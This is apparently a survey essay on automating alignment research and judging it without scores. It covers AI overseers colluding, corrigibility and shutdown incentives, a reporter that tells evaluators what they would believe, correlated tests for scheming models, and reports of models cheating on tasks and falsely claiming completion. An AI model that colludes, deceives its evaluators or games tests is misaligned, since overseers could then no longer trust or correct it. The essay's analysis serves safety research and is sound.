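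The search would still need a list of opponents, and the ranking of agents would depend on that list. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. An agent that is best against one population can therefore do poorly against another. They looked for a natural definition of the best agent, found several obstacles, and left the question open. The form of the candidate agents also matters. They proved that an agent that considers only its opponent's move against it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, so a search restricted to such agents would never find PrudentBot, which does both.

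### Alignment theory in Lean

FairBot as described may search through proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers a version that stops at proofs of length k, and so always makes a move. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized the theory of such bounded programs in Lean. They also determined the outcome of a match between two programs, which had been an open problem. Where an outcome depends on an unanswered question about the length of proofs, their Lean theorem makes that dependence explicit.

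Barasz and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as the good outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues worry about it because many oversight schemes have one AI system check another. If both systems do better by not reporting each other, mutual cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on them. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. The same kind of theorem can therefore be good or bad news depending on what the game represents, and the Lean code does not determine which.

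An earlier formalisation concerns debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) considered questions whose answer comes from a long computation that repeatedly consults an uncertain source, such as human judgement. They proved that a judge with limited resources is more likely than not to reach the right answer, and that the honest debater doesn't need the unlimited computing power that earlier theory had assumed.

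The theorem requires that small changes in the source's answers have a limited effect on the result. Some arguments meet this condition much more easily than others. Suppose a computation uses 100 independent judgements and accepts only if all of them are favourable. If each judgement is favourable 99% of the time, the computation accepts about 37% of the time. At 98%, it accepts only about 13% of the time. If it averaged the judgements instead, a one-point change in each would change the result by one point. The judge has to do more work when the computation is more sensitive, so the theorem's practical value depends on how sensitive real arguments are, which is an empirical question.

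Irving and colleagues published a Lean proof of the theorem in November 2023. The notes to the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, list its differences from the paper. The Lean proof shows that the protocol gives correct answers and counts how often each party consults the source, but leaves out memory and other computing time. It also defines sensitivity slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and described formalising it as a fun exercise, useful for learning how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3. He added that the basic setting was now in place if the team wanted to formalise follow-up results.

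Later papers vary in how much they claim for such proofs. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. The paper presents its Lean proof as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. But the theorem applies equally well to an agent that consistently prefers to do harm, and economists had accepted it for decades, so the Lean proof adds little to existing knowledge about alignment. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) is more careful to distinguish whether its conclusions follow from its definitions and assumptions, which Lean has checked, from whether a deployed system satisfies those assumptions.

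### Theorems that are true and empty

A theorem about safe agents usually has the form "every agent that satisfies these assumptions behaves safely". If no agent can satisfy the assumptions, the theorem is true but doesn't apply to any agent.

A small slip can cause this. Suppose someone wants to describe an agent that always picks the best available action, and assumes that the chosen action c has a higher value than every available action a, or u(c) > u(a). Since c is itself an available action, we can set a = c, which gives u(c) > u(c). This is impossible, so no agent fits the description. Lean will then accept a short proof that every such agent is harmless, and another that every such agent is harmful. Writing ≥ instead of > fixes the definition, and those proofs no longer work.

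Assumptions can also turn out to be impossible after people have come to rely on them. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released a disproof in October 2026. Theorems that begin "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds" are still correct, but they no longer support their conclusions. A safety theorem that assumes some problem is too hard for an AI system could likewise stop supporting its conclusion if that assumption were disproved.

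A formal statement can also be meaningful but differ from what its author intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI system formalising "3/2 = 1.5". If the system doesn't specify that the numbers may be fractions, Lean treats them as whole numbers and rounds down, and the system ends up proving that 3/2 = 1. A more serious case involves Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI announced that its model had proved the theory's existence, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a group of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects to the statement rather than its proof. He argues that the code establishes a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

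Requiring an example of an agent that satisfies the assumptions would have exposed the faulty definition above. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, lists such examples alongside its Lean proofs and marks the statistical claims that it assumes without proof. The example could be trivial, though, such as an agent that never does anything. *Lean Atlas* describes a tool that goes through everything a theorem depends on and picks out the definitions that can affect its meaning, so that a person has to read only those. De Moura told a Stanford meeting that checking whether statements and definitions capture what a paper intends will remain a human activity, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

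The danger is greatest when a search can choose the definitions as well as the proof. An evaluator that rewards any checked theorem called "safety" would favour impossible assumptions, because they make the shortest proofs. People therefore have to know what they want to prove and fix the statement before the search starts.

### The wrong definition of corrigibility

Alignment researchers have often not known this. Corrigibility means accepting correction, including being switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to define it for an agent with a shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases three of their conditions: the agent shuts down if someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent this, and has no incentive to press the button itself.

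Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 0 for shutting down, it gains by disabling its shutdown button, and if it gets 20, it gains by pressing the button itself. Utility indifference, a proposal that Soares and colleagues examined, gives the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If p is the probability of a press, the agent expects (1 − p) × 10 + p × 10 = 10 points whatever p is, so it has no reason to influence the button either way. A proof checker would readily accept this arithmetic.

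Now suppose the wire to the button has come loose. The agent expects 10 points of progress on its task if it leaves the wire alone and 9 if it repairs it, so it leaves the wire alone. Because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, it has no reason to keep the button working or to make the agents it creates obey it. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do both, and concluded that none of the proposals they had looked at met all of their requirements.

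Indifference seemed to express what people meant by corrigibility, and the algebra was sound, but an example showed that it didn't capture what they meant. A proof checker could have confirmed that an indifferent agent won't repair the wire, but only after somebody had thought to ask about the wire and decided that the answer was unacceptable.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a newer definition of corrigibility and proves that agents can meet it exactly in a simple one-round game. For longer periods, it bounds the probability that an agent violates the definition, provided that the agent has learned each objective to within a small error and plans almost optimally. The first condition includes much of the alignment problem, because for many objectives nobody knows how to measure whether a model has learned them accurately.

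### Proofs from general models

General models have now found proofs without graded scores, although the lack of partial credit looked like a serious obstacle to automated proof until 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems. OpenAI put the cost of all the text the model needed to find the solutions at about $2,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model wrote the Lean versions of its proofs afterwards, so Lean confirmed the finished arguments but did not guide the search.

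On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results and include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing per result. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, needs a separate scoring program for every problem. The newer models may still have benefited from practice with Lean. Duclaux and colleagues describe Lean's verdicts as a potential source of training rewards.

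About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and the other two depended on that one. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to correct the description of what had been proved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, and was mainly concerned about the ones without a Lean proof. Mathematicians also wanted to know whether the results were relevant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in his own field and considered seven of them relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

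A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written argument that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the same theorem. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

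Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound in another way. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but people who want to know why it is true can't assume that the paper's explanation is correct.

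### A proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists published a joint statement accusing AI companies of pursuing goals "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. They said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). The complaint is an instance of Goodhart's law. When only people solved famous problems, a solution usually brought new ideas that other mathematicians could learn from, so counting solutions was a fair measure of progress. A model that produces hundreds of manuscripts in one release, some of them barely readable, weakens that connection. Terence Tao, who signed the statement, had earlier suggested testing whether somebody can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

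Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and can do the same with machine-checked theorems. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish.

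Nguyen's argument is strongest for theorems that people want to use. If a company has a precise oversight protocol and needs to know whether two colluding systems could defeat it, a checked proof is valuable even if nobody can follow it. The company has to understand the statement and its assumptions, but not every step of the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division of labour for overseeing AI in general, with the verifier checking the answer and a person checking the question.

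A proof checker is less useful as an evaluator where theorists are still trying to find out what to ask. A proof about utility indifference would not have made anyone safer, whereas the example of the loose wire changed what people thought corrigibility required. A model that proves theorems easily could still speed up this work by helping researchers test definitions. They could use it to find out whether any agent satisfies a proposed definition, whether some obviously dangerous agent does too, and what else follows from the definition. An unexpectedly easy proof would be a useful warning. For example, the first version of ARC's matching sampling principle allowed the explanation of a network to contain the answer, and a capable prover told to prove that version might well have exploited the loophole immediately. People would still have to recognise it as a loophole and decide what to change.

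Few alignment questions are yet stated in a form that a prover could work on. *lunatic at large's shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, urges researchers to formalise their questions soon and notes that Lean's main mathematical library contains almost no game theory. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) has begun to collect open problems for mathematicians. One is to find how long the proofs searched by two bounded FairBots must be to guarantee that the bots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues showed only that some sufficient length exists. Unlike most theorems, this one allows partial credit, since any checked proof of a smaller bound improves on the last. If the required length turned out to be astronomically large, the cooperation result would still be true but would have no bearing on real systems.

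## The arguments about alignment questions that have no score

Some central questions in alignment have neither a precise statement to prove nor a known answer to compare against. The evidence on them is mostly arguments, many of them about whether AI can safely take over research that no program can score. A problem that ARC set out in 2021 shows how a question can be hard to score even when its answer is yes or no.

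### Two reporters with the same score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge only the video. Keeping the diamond safe produces a good video, but so does losing the diamond and feeding the camera a fake picture.

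A predictor that correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a robbery must somehow represent the fake picture. Christiano and colleagues want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, and train it on cases that people can label with confidence.

This training could produce two very different reporters. The "direct translator" answers according to what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

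| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | A diamond | None that is reliable | No | Yes |

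Both reporters get full marks on the first three rows, and people can't supply a reliable label for the fourth. If people label it anyway, they will write "yes", and the human simulator will score higher. Suppose ten of the 1,000 examples in a training set are fakes that fooled the people who labelled them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990, so a search that kept the higher-scoring reporter would discard the honest one.

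It isn't obvious which reporter training would produce if the labels were perfect. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening. The weak-to-strong experiments give this hope only partial support, since strong students copied some of their weak teachers' mistakes but not all. Translation may also become harder as the predictor's model of the world grows more complicated, while simulating a person stays about as hard.

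*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, meaning one that accurately reports its own beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an answer about rainfall, but not one about sunshine, which the reports leave out. An agent that predicts what the evaluator would accept could earn exactly the same feedback as an honest one.

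The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show how often training would go wrong in practice. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals, which ARC had already suspected a solution would need. But the limit is serious for an evaluator that sees only answers, because collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it.

Researchers can score a small version of the problem if they know the true answers. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, gave a model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's proposed answer, and rewarded it for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each training prompt also described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed, a setting they had left out of training. The model then accepted 22% of wrong answers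 on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions.

The method worked in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three, a split the average doesn't show. Harris and colleagues could tell which runs had failed because they knew the sums. Someone using the method to ask about a fact no human knows would have no such check.

### A builder and a breaker

ARC had no score for proposed solutions, so it used a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the argument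 succeeds, the breaker must find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

The builder might propose having one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then supply the labels. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera software that the observer doesn't think to check, the observer will be fooled, but the label will still be right. A reporter that simulates this observer would now score worse.

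The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter passes the training but still fails if the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder might then propose using AI assistants to teach people such facts. The breaker replies that a network may learn them in training with far fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that requires only slightly more resources than training the system without one. Within that limit, human understanding could stay behind the predictor's.

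This game can reject an idea without an experiment, and unlike a low score, a counterexample shows what went wrong. But the breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, so an engineer could reasonably object that the game rejects methods that would work on every system anyone actually builds. ARC accepts that its counterexamples may never arise in practice, but argues that a method which works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. That is a good reason to look for methods with no known counterexample, but it doesn't justify ignoring a useful method that has one. The game also can't prove that a surviving method works, since the breaker may have failed to think of the situation that would break it.

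In early 2022 ARC opened the game to the public. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), a proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on ARC's list and the breaker had to invent a new one. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and spent $274,000 on prizes for 32 of them and honourable mentions for another 24.

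A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, whatever is really happening, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that would fit the video, then describes that situation. Its answers vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond.

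Another proposal was to penalise sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. In its example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing has changed in the room. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change inside the network but a huge change in what it represents, so an honest reporter's answer would jump too.

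ARC wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. It also admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In its later estimation challenge, by contrast, a program graded more than 1,400 entries by one formula. ARC had hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better why it was difficult. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 document.

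### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. He counts the work on latent knowledge as the kind he calls "conceptual research".

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a precise measure improved | Reducing a model's rate of reward hacking |
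| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Showing that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Identifying new threats, or criticising a method nobody can test yet |

A question's category depends on which checks are available, not on how much original thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. A question can also move between categories. Researchers discussed deceptive AI systems in theory for years before models became capable enough for experiments.

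Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research because much of it is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Alignment researchers even have advantages over biologists, since they can inspect every number inside the system they study and repeat experiments at computer speed. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate fuzzy work, such as business strategies and ideas for new medicines, and the same techniques may help with alignment.

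His immediate goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check, much as they might build an AI physicist without first doing much physics. He expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence will require conceptual work, and he wants to use automated experiments to find out how far people can trust AI systems to do it.

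Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. These experiments can be scored because somebody knows the answer in advance. However, inserted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, and the same weakness applies to hidden behaviours that researchers plant in models.

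Carlsmith also suggests training an AI system on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to predict how it will do on problems nobody can check. This is a sensible test for most kinds of failure. But a human simulator would pass on every problem that people can check and fail only on those they can't. Even with good results, we would need some other reason to think that the system isn't simulating its evaluators.

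The experiments of 2026 support part of Carlsmith's case. Agents greatly improved weak-to-strong training and reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, but those were "number go up" tasks. Chen and colleagues contrast their benchmarks with hard-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, and expect people to choose or build the benchmarks. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions, which are closer to normal science, the agents' papers were clear rejections. That could change quickly with better models, but a good score is not yet good evidence that agents can do normal science.

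### Is capability research easier to automate?

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought he had drawn the line between normal science and conceptual research in the wrong place. One had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, and found one measurement of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. Both experiments could be repeatable, so noticing this takes conceptual thought rather than more repetitions.

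Carlsmith replied that his categories concern checking, and that further experiments can test the explanation once someone suggests it. The reader answered that this works only for ideas that someone has already put forward. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's report that a paper overlooks some specific thing, but has no comparable way to check a report that it overlooks nothing. This seems to me the strongest objection to Carlsmith's optimism, because a decision to release a system depends partly on the claim that nobody has missed an important way for it to fail.

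Another reader argued that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. In the long run, developers can judge capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity an economy run by AI produces. Alignment has no such outside measure, so evaluating it depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. Capability researchers can also recover from nearly any failure and try again. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, and said it makes slowing capability research more important.

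He had already conceded much of this in the essay. An AI system that games its evaluation in capability research may ruin a training run and waste its developers' time and money, but if it introduces an error into the argument that a system is safe, they may not get a second attempt. He also worries that companies may automate their own AI research long before they automate biology, in which case the commercial incentive to build tools for judging fuzzy work would still exist but would produce them too late.

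*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* gives two reasons safety research might be harder to automate: researchers can't safely test their techniques on a superintelligence, and alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs. Automated alignment research could still be useful even if both are true. It needs to solve the problems of each new level of capability before systems reach that level, and it could do so even if capability research were faster.

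### Proxies for a property nobody can safely measure

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic than Carlsmith. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. The plan starts with agents that are not scheming and relies on each generation differing only slightly from the last. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research.

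Their argument begins with the difficulty of measuring whether a powerful system would do something catastrophic. The direct test is to give it the opportunity, which risks causing the catastrophe, so researchers must use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and probes of a network's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results show about the system they want to release. Capability researchers need this judgement much less often, because they can usually run the new system on the task they care about.

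Such judgements also enter work that looks well defined. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to invent, how to interpret an ambiguous response and which results to report. A program can confirm that the test ran correctly and still miss a poor choice among these.

A reader who verifies physical AI systems thought Bowkis and colleagues had counted too much as unmeasurable. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, then measure how many their tests have covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. This replaces part of an overall judgement with a number, and engineers can add new failures to the list. The reply is a good one where the danger lies in an untested situation. The reader acknowledged that the method helps much less if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Nobody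 can show that a list is complete, either.

### Three tests with one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues next argue that researchers have to combine many pieces of evidence, whose errors may be related. Suppose three tests each pass a scheming model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each test's errors come from one shared flaw, such as a wrong assumption about how a scheming model behaves. In 5% of cases, the flaw makes all three tests fail at once. In the other 95%, each test fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds only about 0.01% to the chance that all three fail. The total is about 5%, fifty times the earlier figure, although each test is as accurate as before. Adding seven more tests with the same flaw would leave the total at about 5%.

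The difference affects the final estimate of whether a model is scheming. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that it is, and the tests always pass a model that isn't. If the errors are independent, three passes should reduce the probability to 0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8), or about 1 in 4,000. With the shared flaw, they should reduce it only to about 1 in 80. A company might reasonably release a system at 1 in 4,000 but hold it back at 1 in 80.

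An obvious remedy is to look for tests that fail together, but checking them in pairs is not enough. Suppose three tests each miss 100 of 1,000 scheming models. If the tests were independent, any two would miss about ten of the same models, and all three would miss about one. But if every pair misses the same ten models, all three tests miss those ten, even though each pair looks independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be correlated in this way even when no two papers are.

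Researchers could try to measure the overlap by running all their tests on models with planted behaviour. Among 56 such models, a 5% shared failure rate would let about three escape every test, which is enough to raise suspicion. But they may have relied on the same wrong assumption when planting the behaviour as when designing the tests. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on one theory of how models come to act as they do. If researchers also used that theory to build their test models, they could wrongly conclude from the experiment that the tests are independent.

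Bowkis and colleagues describe the possibility that a new model learns to manipulate its own training, which would make every paper that assumed models can't do this unreliable at the same time. Something similar happened in the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how often loans would fail together using data from years in which house prices had only risen. When prices fell, many loans failed at once. The analysts' arithmetic for combining the risks was sound, but it relied on a pattern that no longer held.

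### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, so Bowkis and colleagues must also assume that errors in research done by AI will be harder to spot. Their most convincing reason is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If reviewers catch some kinds of mistakes and not others, training will tend to remove the kinds they catch and leave errors that look fine to them.

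AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer can easily understand that error once it comes up, but few human researchers would make it. Other clues could be much harder to notice, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small details of style. Copies of one model are likely to repeat one another's errors, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, the arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

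Bowkis and colleagues point out that models already mislead people on hard tasks. In Anthropic's tests on impossible programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of cases. These figures show that the behaviour is common, but they come from tasks where testers could detect it, so they don't measure how often models make undetected errors in research.

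One reader expected people to sensibly give unreliable research less weight, so a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, not false confidence. This is a fair criticism of any argument that assumes people accept everything agents write. But how much less weight to give the research depends on how its errors are related, which people don't know. In the example of the three tests, a cautious reviewer might raise the estimated risk of error tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and still underestimate it by a factor of five.

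Science usually recovers from misplaced confidence. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether until experiments and a better theory made the belief untenable, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because the error may only come to light when a misaligned system is released. They conclude that agents must perform hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and that training them on human approval won't be enough.

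### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note from the UK AI Security Institute, focuses on this last difficulty. Its author points out that researchers often have to trade off how direct feedback is against how safe it is to get. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects in a person.

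Unlike fuzzy tasks, tasks of this type may have a clear criterion of success, and the test might even be quick. People avoid the test because a failure could do too much damage.

The note compares three ways of training an AI system to make money. Its developers could reward it for the value of an imaginary portfolio, a real portfolio or a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and even an irresponsible company could learn from several failures. An idea for improving AI capabilities likewise leads eventually to a benchmark result that developers can safely observe. (The resulting system may still be dangerous. The note claims only that collecting the feedback is fairly safe.)

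The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to build one and see whether a catastrophe follows. One indirect test is to ask people whether the alignment research looks good, but this rewards persuasive errors. The note's author thinks a great deal depends on whether researchers can find tasks between these extremes, with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

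One reply to the note was that AI has so far progressed rapidly but continuously, and that companies now release models more often, with smaller gaps in capability between them. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, a failed alignment method might cause a minor incident before it could cause a disaster. This is the best answer to the argument, because developers could learn from the minor incident. But it depends on failures appearing early and visibly. A system that behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control would provide no small failure to learn from, however gradually its abilities had grown.

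The same reply pointed out that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. That weakens the case for leaving the work to humans, but it doesn't make automating it safer. The difficulty can do more damage when machines produce research faster than people can review it.

### What a missing score costs

Bad ideas are harder to reject without a score. An evaluator can discard a broken sorting routine in a second, without anyone having to understand it. Rejecting a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge took someone who understood both the proposal and the earlier counterexamples. This took less work in ARC's game than an experiment would have, but still far too much for the thousands of candidates in an evaluator-driven search.

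Language models could take the breaker's role and try to defeat thousands of proposals. People can often check a counterexample more easily than they can find one, so this might remove many bad ideas. It would be less useful for accepting good ones. If a model fails to break a proposal, the proposal may be sound, or the model may have missed the same flaw as everyone else.

Without a score, researchers also lose an easy way to settle disagreements. Anyone who doubts that a cap set of 512 vectors exists can run the check. Carlsmith reports that some people in alignment think conceptual research is almost the only kind that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. He notes that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, so judgement without a score isn't arbitrary. But it is a weaker basis for action, because a well-made argument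 can still have a false conclusion.

The decision to release a powerful system may rest with people who can't follow the argument. A reader of the note compares them to the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The reader suggests that a mathematician could check the proofs and engineers could check the design, but wouldn't want the world's safety to depend on this. Each expert could be right about their part and the whole could still fail if nobody had checked how the parts fit together.

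### What a forced score costs

Choosing a number and optimising it does not necessarily solve these problems. For the SmartVault, the natural choice is the share of labelled questions that a reporter answers correctly. This share is exact and easy to compute and agree on, but an honest reporter can get the same score as one that tells people what they would believe anyway. A higher score would show only that reporters were getting better at questions people could already answer.

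Forcing a score onto a problem also commits researchers to one version of the question before anyone knows whether it is the right one. Agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could improve PGR, but people had chosen PGR and the problem it measures. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. If such a measure has a subtle flaw, every later project that optimises it will have the same flaw, even though the results will seem separate.

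Evaluator-driven search could miss new concepts for a related reason. Before Christiano and colleagues distinguished the direct translator from the human simulator, a benchmark of correct answers would have counted both as successes. The distinction gave people a reason to distrust a good score but didn't improve any score, so a search that rewarded only higher scores would not have rewarded it.

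A serious reply to these arguments is that a flawed number can lead to better ideas than an open-ended discussion. ARC found details of its estimation method by trying to beat sampling, and the weak-to-strong set-up turned a vague worry about supervising smarter systems into an experiment that anyone can run. In both cases, people thought hard about the question before choosing a number that captured part of it, and they could still reject a high-scoring answer that taught them nothing. The danger is much greater if a high score leads directly to a system's release, because nobody gets to check first whether the number measured the right thing.

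## Model and human judges as substitutes for a score

Researchers constantly judge work that no program can score, as when they review papers, choose between projects and mark dissertations. People are too slow to supply ratings for an automated search. If a model could reliably reproduce their judgements, the search could use its ratings on alignment questions that have no evaluator.

### Four ways to turn a judgement into a number

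A standard method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for an experimental plan gives 5 points for a direct measure of honesty, 3 for a control group and 2 for a realistic budget. A plan that meets only the first two criteria gets 8 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that if the only criterion is that the answer matches a known one, the rubric becomes an exact check.

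| Form of judgement | Number it produces | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Weighted share of criteria met | Decisions by experts or stronger models on the same criteria |
| Pairwise comparison | Share of comparisons a candidate wins | Experts' choices between the same pairs |
| Panel of experts | Average rating or majority vote | The members' agreement with each other, or later results |
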